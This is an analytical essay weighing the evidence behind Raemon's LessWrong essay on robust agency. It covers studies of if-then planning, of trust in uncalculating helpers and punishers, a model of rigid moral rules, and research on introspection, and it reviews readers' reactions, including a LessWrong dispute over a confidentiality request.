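Psychologists have much stronger evidence for a modest kind of policy, the implementation intention, which LessWrong users call a trigger-action plan. Gollwitzer and Oettingen explain that an ordinary goal specifies only the result a person wants, while an implementation intention also specifies when, where and how to act. For example, "I want to exercise more" becomes "when I get home on Tuesday, I will put on my running shoes before I sit down". The plan ties the action to a cue, so the person doesn't have to decide again when the cue occurs.

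Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025), in *The when and how of planning*, combined 642 tests of such plans. The plans helped with thoughts, feelings and behaviour, with average effects between 0.27 and 0.66 standard deviations depending on the outcome. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.27 means about 61% of people who made plans did better than the average person who did not, and an effect of 0.66 means about 75% did. Gollwitzer and Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis, which covered 94 studies and more than 8,000 people, found an effect of 0.65.

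Plans had larger effects when they took an explicit if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people were highly motivated to reach the goal. They can therefore do less for someone with conflicting desires, such as a person who half wants to give up smoking. Better wording may not solve her motivation problem, and Raemon would tell her to settle the conflict first.

This is the best-supported part of Raemon's advice, but the evidence supports only a narrow form of it. An if-then plan for going running is much simpler than a policy for dealing with confused allies and hostile strangers. The tests also measure only whether a plan helps people reach a given goal, so they provide no evidence that people can design good general rules for living. Gollwitzer, a leading proponent of the technique, co-wrote both meta-analyses. His involvement is no reason to dismiss a result based on hundreds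 of tests, but a meta-analysis by researchers with less at stake would be welcome.

### Helping without checking the cost

Raemon wants people to be visibly trustworthy and also to judge whether cooperating is worthwhile. Experiments on trust suggest these aims can conflict, because people who stop to work out what they would give up by doing a favour may seem less trustworthy.

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two online experiments. In one, participants could find out what helping would cost them before deciding. In the other, the experimenters recorded how long participants spent considering the cost. People were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they decided. Observers trusted these uncalculating helpers more, and the helpers were in fact more trustworthy.

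Later attempts to repeat the findings have had mixed results. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, by Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, retested one central result from each of 26 papers, including this one. This paper's result did not replicate in a test with 1,826 participants, compared with 735 in the original. FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as a failure. Holzmeister and colleagues note that one failed result does not necessarily discredit the others in the same paper.

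Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, ran a broader test in five experiments with 13,073 people in Britain. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. In the experiment closest to the original, a participant with 10 pence learned that one player had entrusted money to another and got nothing back. The participant could pay to give the victim 15 pence. This cost between nothing and 10 pence, and the participant could check the price before deciding or decide without looking.

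An observer then received 10 pence and could send any part of it to the participant. The experimenters tripled whatever the observer sent, and the participant chose how much to return. The amount sent measures trust, and the share returned measures trustworthiness.

78% of participants checked the price when observers could not see whether they had, compared with 69% when observers could. Helpers who had not checked returned 48.7% of the money, and those who had returned 43.5%, so not checking was some indication of character.

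The evidence that observers noticed this is weaker. Observers sent 63.4% of their money to helpers who had not looked and 60.6% to those who had, a difference that was not statistically significant, although a Bayesian analysis favoured a real effect. Among observers who had understood the instructions very well, the gap was 5.6 percentage points and just reached significance. *Helping and Punishing Without a Second Thought*, a plain-language account of the work, says the researchers largely replicated the original findings. This is a fair description of how helpers behaved, but it somewhat overstates the evidence on how observers judged them.

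Weighing the cost of a favour therefore seems to damage a person's reputation only slightly, at least among strangers playing for pennies. In the full sample, the penalty was less than a third of a penny out of ten. The game also leaves out the situation that concerns Raemon, in which cooperating does more harm than good, because helping always gave the victim 15 pence and never cost more than 10.

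People can also deliberate in advance. Someone may decide once that she will help close friends move house, then say yes immediately whenever one asks. This would fit Raemon's advice and might look uncalculating to her friends, though none of the experiments covered here compares a considered policy with a spontaneous impulse.

Engeler and Raihani also tested punishment, which Raemon counts among the tools of a robust agent. Participants could pay to take money from the player who had kept everything. Again they checked the price less often when observers could see them, 54% of the time instead of 67%, but observers did not trust punishers who hadn't checked any more than those who had. Observers also sent less money to punishers than to helpers. Among people who had not checked the price, helpers received 63% of the observer's money and punishers 49%. A policy of punishing cheats may deter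 them, but it earns less trust from bystanders than helping does.

### Why fixed rules may earn more trust

*Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) mathematically models the case missing from these experiments. The paper contains no new data, but it gives a reason a person might do well to keep a rule even when an exception would be justified.

Two flatmates illustrate the model. If each cleans whenever it seems reasonable, neither has to scrub the bathroom while ill. But a lazy flatmate can claim to be overwhelmed with work, and the other cannot tell whether this is true. Under a fixed rota, anyone who misses a turn has plainly broken the rule.

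In the model, cleaning lowers a person's payoff by 0.5 on an ordinary day, and keeping the other person's trust raises it by 2 in the next round. People differ in patience, which is how much they value a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. Under the rota, cleaning is worthwhile for anyone with a patience of at least 0.5/2, or 0.25. If the household accepts excuses and a false one works 40% of the time, shirking loses a person's trust only 60% of the time, and the threshold rises to 0.5/(0.6 × 2), or about 0.42. People whose patience falls between the two thresholds clean only if the household doesn't accept excuses.

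The rota also leads some people to clean on bad days, when the cleaner loses 2 and others gain only 0.75. The group would be better off if they skipped it, but those with a patience above about 0.67 clean anyway to protect their reputation, for a net loss of 1.25 each. Flexible rules are therefore better where people are patient and excuses are easy to check. As patience falls and excuses become harder to check, only rigid rules can sustain cooperation, and eventually no rules can.

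This gives a reason for simple policies besides Raemon's point that they are easier to understand. In the model, the flexible rule fails even though observers fully understand it, because they cannot verify the circumstances. Lie-Panis and colleagues predict flexible rules among families, friends and close teams, and rigid ones among strangers and in large groups. Someone who follows Raemon's advice to weigh each case may therefore do well at home, but colleagues in a large organisation may trust her less for it.

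### Examining one's own reasons

Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler's *Thinking Too Much* (1991) complicates Raemon's recommendation of self-understanding. They had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked for a consumer magazine. Before rating them, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.55 for the other students. In another experiment, students choosing university courses also departed further from expert opinion when they had examined their reasons.

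Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people think of reasons that are easy to put into words, such as a jam's texture, and then change their minds to match. This is a problem for legibility as well as introspection, because the reasons that are easiest to explain to others may not lead to good choices.

However, the experiment was small and concerned a matter of taste, and people who agree with experts don't necessarily enjoy their food more. The students also analysed their reasons only once, without practice or any way to check them. A man who suspects that skipping lunch makes him irritable can eat lunch for two weeks and see whether his temper improves, which depends much less on introspection.

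Practice might make a difference, and the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning and planning, tried to measure its effects with a survey published in 2015. The survey compared what attendees reported about themselves before and after a workshop. It had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the workshop from other changes in people's lives. People often sign up for such courses when things are going badly, and many would have recovered anyway. Those who have spent several days and a good deal of money on a workshop may also want to believe that it helped. Making a random half of the applicants wait a year, and surveying them too, would have accounted for changes unrelated to the workshop, but not for attendees' wish to believe it worked.

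## What readers objected to, tried and reported

LessWrong's users have voted on the essay, reviewed it, and in a few cases described how they changed their own behaviour.

### The vote

LessWrong's review of its 2018 writing ended in January 2020 with a vote on 75 posts. Of the 430 eligible users, 59 voted. Raemon's essay scored 55 points and tied for 31st place with three other posts. The winner, by Demski and Garrabrant, scored 209.

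Users of the Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical research on AI safety, gave the essay 3 of its 55 points, which put it 62nd on their list. They may have cared less about an essay on personal conduct, but that is probably not the only reason, since they gave 61 points to an essay by Yudkowsky that was not about AI either. The total does not show whether they disliked Raemon's essay or mostly ignored it.

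The organisers warned that the ranking was accurate only to within about ten places. Around 17 people voted on a typical post, so two or three changed votes could move it that far. The organisers also mistakenly listed the posts with the fewest nominations first for the first half of the voting period, which may have helped Raemon. Posts near the top of the ballot got 15–30% more voters, and Raemon's essay was probably among them, since only two nominations appear in its comments. Extra voters would tend to raise a post's score because positive votes outnumbered negative ones by almost five to one across the ballot.

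People were voting on how much they valued Raemon's essay, and most had no way of knowing whether its advice works. Interest seems to have peaked early. Of 28 later posts and comments that link to it, 19 date from 2019 and 2020, and the most recent is from April 2026.

### A review from one of its inspirations

Zvi Mowshowitz, who said he was one of the people who inspired the essay, reviewed the first version. He strongly approved of the advice and knew of no better account of it. But he thought the essay didn't include the reasons he cared so much about the subject, and he doubted that reading it would make many people more robust. He called it a good first attempt, wouldn't have minded seeing it in the final selection, and wondered whether somebody needed to try again.

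Raemon answered that he had originally meant to illustrate an idea rather than argue for it, and that he could reasonably have left the argument for a later post. He wasn't sure that the reasons he added in the rewrite matched Zvi's, and asked whether anyone had significantly different ones. Zvi had not given his own reasons in the review, so the people Raemon learned this outlook from may have a better case for it than the one he published.

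Another user later asked Raemon whether the term had become the quick test he had hoped for, one that shows whether two people share an approach. He said it had definitely been useful with people he worked with closely, such as the LessWrong team. He had no strong sense that it had helped anyone else, and a vague impression that the sort of people who inspired it found it too obvious to be interesting. When the user suggested that the essay mainly served to identify people who were already good at this, Raemon said it worked better as a guide for newcomers, since he could usually have long conversations about agency with anyone he wanted to assess.

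Raemon had wanted a shorthand for people in three large communities who might not know each other well, but he could vouch for a benefit only among close colleagues. Matt Goldenberg's experience was closer to that aim. He rejected robust agency as a goal for himself, but nominated the essay because it had helped him understand how certain rationalists think and where he disagreed with them.

### What one reader changed

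The most concrete report comes from Jacob, who posts as Bird Concept. When he nominated Raemon's essay, he listed things it had led him to do or consider doing.

He would not pass on private information even to his closest friends, so that they would know he could keep a secret. He noticed a short-term incentive to do the opposite, because sharing a secret makes two people feel closer, although it also shows the listener that the speaker passes secrets on. He would not share passwords with close friends either, even once. He trusted them not to lose or misuse a password, but thought having it would make them a weak point for anyone trying to get at him. He considered this very unlikely, but wanted to practice following one policy in every case.

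Jacob also wanted to be able to make deals with himself. If he had planned a day of rest but woke up excited about work, he might rest anyway, even if working seemed more valuable just then, so that different parts of him would learn that he kept such agreements. He also considered deciding in advance what would make him stop trusting a person or conclude that an organisation was doing harm, and later comparing what happened with those limits. He thought he should get angry with his friends slightly more often, to show that he had principles and would defend them predictably.

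Zvi wrote that these were exactly the adjustments he would hope for, and that the essay might therefore be better than he had thought. He asked whether anyone else had something similar to report, but nobody in the comments did.

Jacob's list shows that a reader can turn the essay into specific habits, but he didn't separate what he had done from what he was only considering, and he reported no results. His friends may trust him more, or they may never have noticed, since they would learn that he had kept a secret only if they found out that he knew something and hadn't told them.

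Nobody knows how many readers tried the advice and gave it up. Most people who comment on an essay about redesigning their own decisions are already drawn to the idea, and someone who found the attempt useless has little reason to come back and say so. There is also no comparison group of similar people who never read the essay. Raemon said he had seen people hurt themselves by rebuilding their decision-making, but he didn't say what they did, how badly it went or whether they recovered.

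### Whether to get angry

Jacob's wish to show more anger is surprising, given the first version's advice not to get upset with people who fail to cooperate. Habryka had objected to that advice in 2018. He wrote that getting upset is often an effective way to create the missing incentive to cooperate. He was reminded of a recent discussion about investing in the commons, in which a way to punish defectors had greatly increased everyone's total wealth. He thought anger probably didn't help in most cases and wasn't recommending more of it, but he doubted that staying calm was essential to being a robust agent.

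Raemon replied that the world is full of people who get upset over norms that contradict one another, so nobody can satisfy them all. He imagined someone, Bob, who gets upset when people do a certain thing, and gets upset again when they keep doing it. After a few rounds, Bob ought to see that his anger achieves nothing, or at most teaches people to avoid the behaviour around him. It also exhausts him. Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, pointed out that people might instead learn to avoid Bob, drop him as a friend or leave him out of anything new, and that neither Bob nor the others would necessarily draw the lesson Raemon expected.

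Raemon agreed that getting upset, or acting upset, works reasonably well on a small scale and can work on a larger one if other people join in. He objected to people doing it unreflectively. He changed the wording but was still not quite happy with it. He thought that anger may be a good policy in a particular situation, but that someone who gets angry by reflex can't be sure it suits the circumstances.

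This leaves Habryka and Raemon fairly close together. Jacob's plan fits Raemon's revised view, since Jacob had thought about when and why to be angry, but it may still be hard to carry out. Anger deters people partly because they believe it is sincere, and a friend who suspects it is calculated may just find it manipulative. Punishing also earned less trust than helping in Engeler and Raihani's experiments.

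### Not cutting corners

In *On Being Robust* (2020), TurnTrout drew a simpler rule from the essay. TurnTrout started from the fear of being exposed as a fraud and recommended living so that there is nothing to expose. In practice, this means not cutting corners unless it is extremely obvious that it is safe.

Most of the examples are mundane. TurnTrout recommends backing up files in several places, setting more than one alarm before a flight, leaving much earlier for meetings, and writing code that isn't messy beneath the parts people see. The most personal example is about mathematics. When beginning to learn formal proofs and about to work with very able people, TurnTrout worried that they would immediately see through someone with shallow knowledge. TurnTrout's answer was to become good enough that this description could not be true.

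TurnTrout argues that it is better to cut no corners by default. Cutting only the pointless ones would save effort, but nobody can reliably tell which those are. TurnTrout compares this misjudgment to the planning fallacy. Just as people underestimate how long a task will take, they overestimate how well their lives will stand up to trouble.

This doesn't quite follow. Suppose there are ten shortcuts that each save an hour, and one of them will cause a problem that takes 20 hours to fix. If you can't tell which one it is, you are better off avoiding them all, because taking them all would save ten hours and lose 20. But if the problem would take only five hours to fix, you would be better off taking them all, even without knowing which is the bad one. TurnTrout's rule therefore makes most sense where being careful takes little effort and failure would do a lot of harm. Backing up files clearly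 qualifies, but another of the examples, learning many related subjects in case one of them contains a key insight, could take years.

TurnTrout reported better results and a greater sense of security after a few years of living this way, but acknowledged in the comments that the explanation in terms of planning came later. As with Jacob, this is one person's account of a policy they chose and liked, and a few years of study and practice might have brought better results and more confidence anyway. A commenter also suggested that part of the problem for someone afraid of being unmasked is the fear itself. TurnTrout agreed that fear was the key problem in impostor syndrome and had not meant to suggest that the main remedy was to become good enough to feel secure.

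Another commenter observed that everyone knows of cases where breaking a rule is harmless or even right. A record of these exceptions and their outcomes might help, but only if past cases are similar enough to future ones. Raemon's rule-makers have the same difficulty when they try to learn from experience in unfamiliar situations.

### Organisations and movements

In July 2019, Raemon extended the idea from individuals to organisations. He thought one should assume by default that an organisation is not an agent at all and may be unable to make certain kinds of credible commitment. This limits its opportunities, because people will not make an exchange that depends on a promise they doubt it can keep.

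He described several ways this happens. Sometimes every decision needs so many approvals that nobody has the power to plan ahead. Sometimes an honest director promises something and the organisation somehow never does it. In other cases, each staff member privately favours the same decision but is afraid to speak up because they don't know that the others agree. In the most puzzling case, everyone agrees openly, in the same room, and the decision still doesn't get made.

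Raemon thought that founders who deliberately tried to build an agent would probably fail too, though they might get closer. He suggested that the best time to establish principles was while an organisation was small enough for everyone to talk easily. He connected this with the startup investor Y Combinator's advice to put off hiring for as long as possible. A commenter objected that the advice is really meant to avoid regular expenses before there is any revenue. Raemon had already called his reading a guess, and said his point was inspired by the advice more than based on it. He also described his examples as closer to poetry than to explicit argument, so they are better read as suggestions about where to look for trouble than as evidence of how common it is.

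Raemon's main condition for group agency is a boundary that keeps some people in and others out. A group that anybody can join at any moment can't maintain a deliberate culture or set of principles, and it can't risk joint projects that fail if a single participant doesn't do their part. Companies have fairly strong boundaries but movements usually don't, so Raemon concluded that it makes little sense to expect a movement to behave as an agent. He thought of movements as places where organisations can find people with similar ideals.

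The original essay hoped to help three communities coordinate better, but by Raemon's own later argument, those communities are too open to adopt a policy or keep a promise. Any improvement would have to come from individuals and organisations within them.

Raemon also wrote frankly about his own progress. A friend he admired solved many problems by treating the parts of his mind as adults who needed to understand and trust one another. Raemon tried similar methods and got little from them. He still had a rather adversarial relationship with himself, and when he had trouble sleeping or staying off Facebook, he blocked the site for 16 hours a day and programmed his computer to shut down every hour of the night from 11 p.m. These are the kind of external constraints edoarad had proposed as an alternative to inner coherence, and Raemon was evidently relying on them nine months after publishing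 his advice.

### Secrecy as a skill

Raemon applied the idea most practically in *Can you keep this confidential?* (2020). He wanted people to be able to rely on him in complicated situations, and he thought that skill at exchanging information, or reliably not exchanging it, made more ambitious strategies possible. But people usually asked him to keep something private in a tone that assumed he could and would. Some said it was confidential and then told him without waiting for an answer.

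He admitted that he was not naturally good at keeping secrets. If a subject came up in conversation, he would sometimes give his thoughts before remembering that they rested on private information. In several years of working on the problem, he had still leaked at least one important piece of information. He could not give a success rate because he hadn't counted the secrets he kept, and he noted that he almost never heard anyone else give one.

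People also mean different things by a secret. One person expects you to take it to your grave, while another only wants you to be discreet until a controversy has passed. Raemon therefore made himself a trigger-action plan. When he notices that a conversation is heading towards private information, in either direction, he proposes a short discussion of privacy and asks:

- Can you keep a secret?
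- How do you know?
- What exactly do you mean by a secret?

He tells the other person about his own record and asks them not to assume he is keeping anything private unless he has specifically said so. He also tries not to have this discussion face to face, in case an expression gives something away. He said in a question session after a talk on the subject that by default he offers to make a small effort to stop information from spreading, and that anyone who wants more is asking him a favour.

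At the same session, johnswentworth raised the problem with the second question that people who are good at keeping secrets can't prove it by listing the secrets they have kept. Ben Pace, a colleague of Raemon's, suggested that small secrets help with this, since friends can sometimes observe how a person handles them. Another participant said that even trivial secrets make it harder to talk or think clearly, because someone who holds 10 or 100 of them must check each sentence against them all before speaking.

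Raemon's impression that hardly anybody takes confidentiality seriously may reflect where he had worked. One commenter had spent more than 20 years at companies with formal agreements and training, and Raemon replied that he had formed his view mostly at small, new organisations. He warned that such organisations build up "integrity debt" when they promise clients privacy without checking that their staff can provide it.

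This is the clearest example of how his advice on legibility should work. Raemon keeps the information private but is open about his policy for handling it and how well he has followed it. A potential confidant who admits to a leak may put some people off, but those who still confide will have a more accurate idea of the risk.

### A dispute over an unstated policy

People can misread one another badly without such a conversation. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. In November 2025, Mikhail Samin published a post criticising Lightcone, and part of the post was about a private conversation between the two men.

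In *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure*, Samin (2025) says that he told Habryka about some of a third party's plans, hoping this would help the two coordinate on goals they shared. Right afterwards, by his account, he messaged Habryka to ask that he use the information only for that purpose, and Habryka declined a week later. Samin felt that people working towards a common goal should be able to share such information without the listener using it against anyone involved. In a revised version, *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, he added that people whose norms differ from the usual ones on a joint project should say so before others confide in them.

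Habryka replied that many of the claims about him and Lightcone were false. As he understood it, Samin had asked for much more than confidentiality, because Habryka would have had to keep the information out of any plans that might hurt the third party's interests. He didn't know how to do that, and would rather not have received the information on those terms. If he would have agreed to secrecy before hearing something, his policy was to agree to it afterwards too. Otherwise, people could offer him something in return, or he would use his judgement and try to respect their wishes where that did not mean giving up much. He said he had treated the information as sensitive and did not think he had done anything with it that Samin would object to.

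Samin disputed this reading of his request. He said he had only wanted Habryka not to actively try to use the information against the third party, and had never expected him to put it out of his mind. He also said that, to the best of his knowledge, none of his criticisms were false.

They also disagreed about what the refusal meant. Samin inferred that Habryka would use the information against the third party if he got the chance. Habryka repeatedly objected that he had only declined to promise *never* to use it in a way that hurt them. Samin answered that he would love to be wrong, but that Habryka had given no examples of when he would hold back. Samin also said that he would have paid a reasonable price for secrecy, but had not offered to because he thought Habryka objected to keeping secrets at all. Habryka doubted that such a bargain would have worked.

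Neither man presented this as an argument about robust agency, but Habryka cited *Can you keep this confidential?* as an example of what he and his colleagues had written about the burden of keeping secrets. It had been public for five years, but a published policy helps only if the other person has read it and knows that it applies. Both men wanted people to know what to expect, but Samin thought the person with unusual norms should speak first, while Habryka thought it should be the person who wants to attach conditions to information. Raemon's habit of raising the subject as soon as he notices it, whether he is about to tell a secret or hear one, works under either rule.
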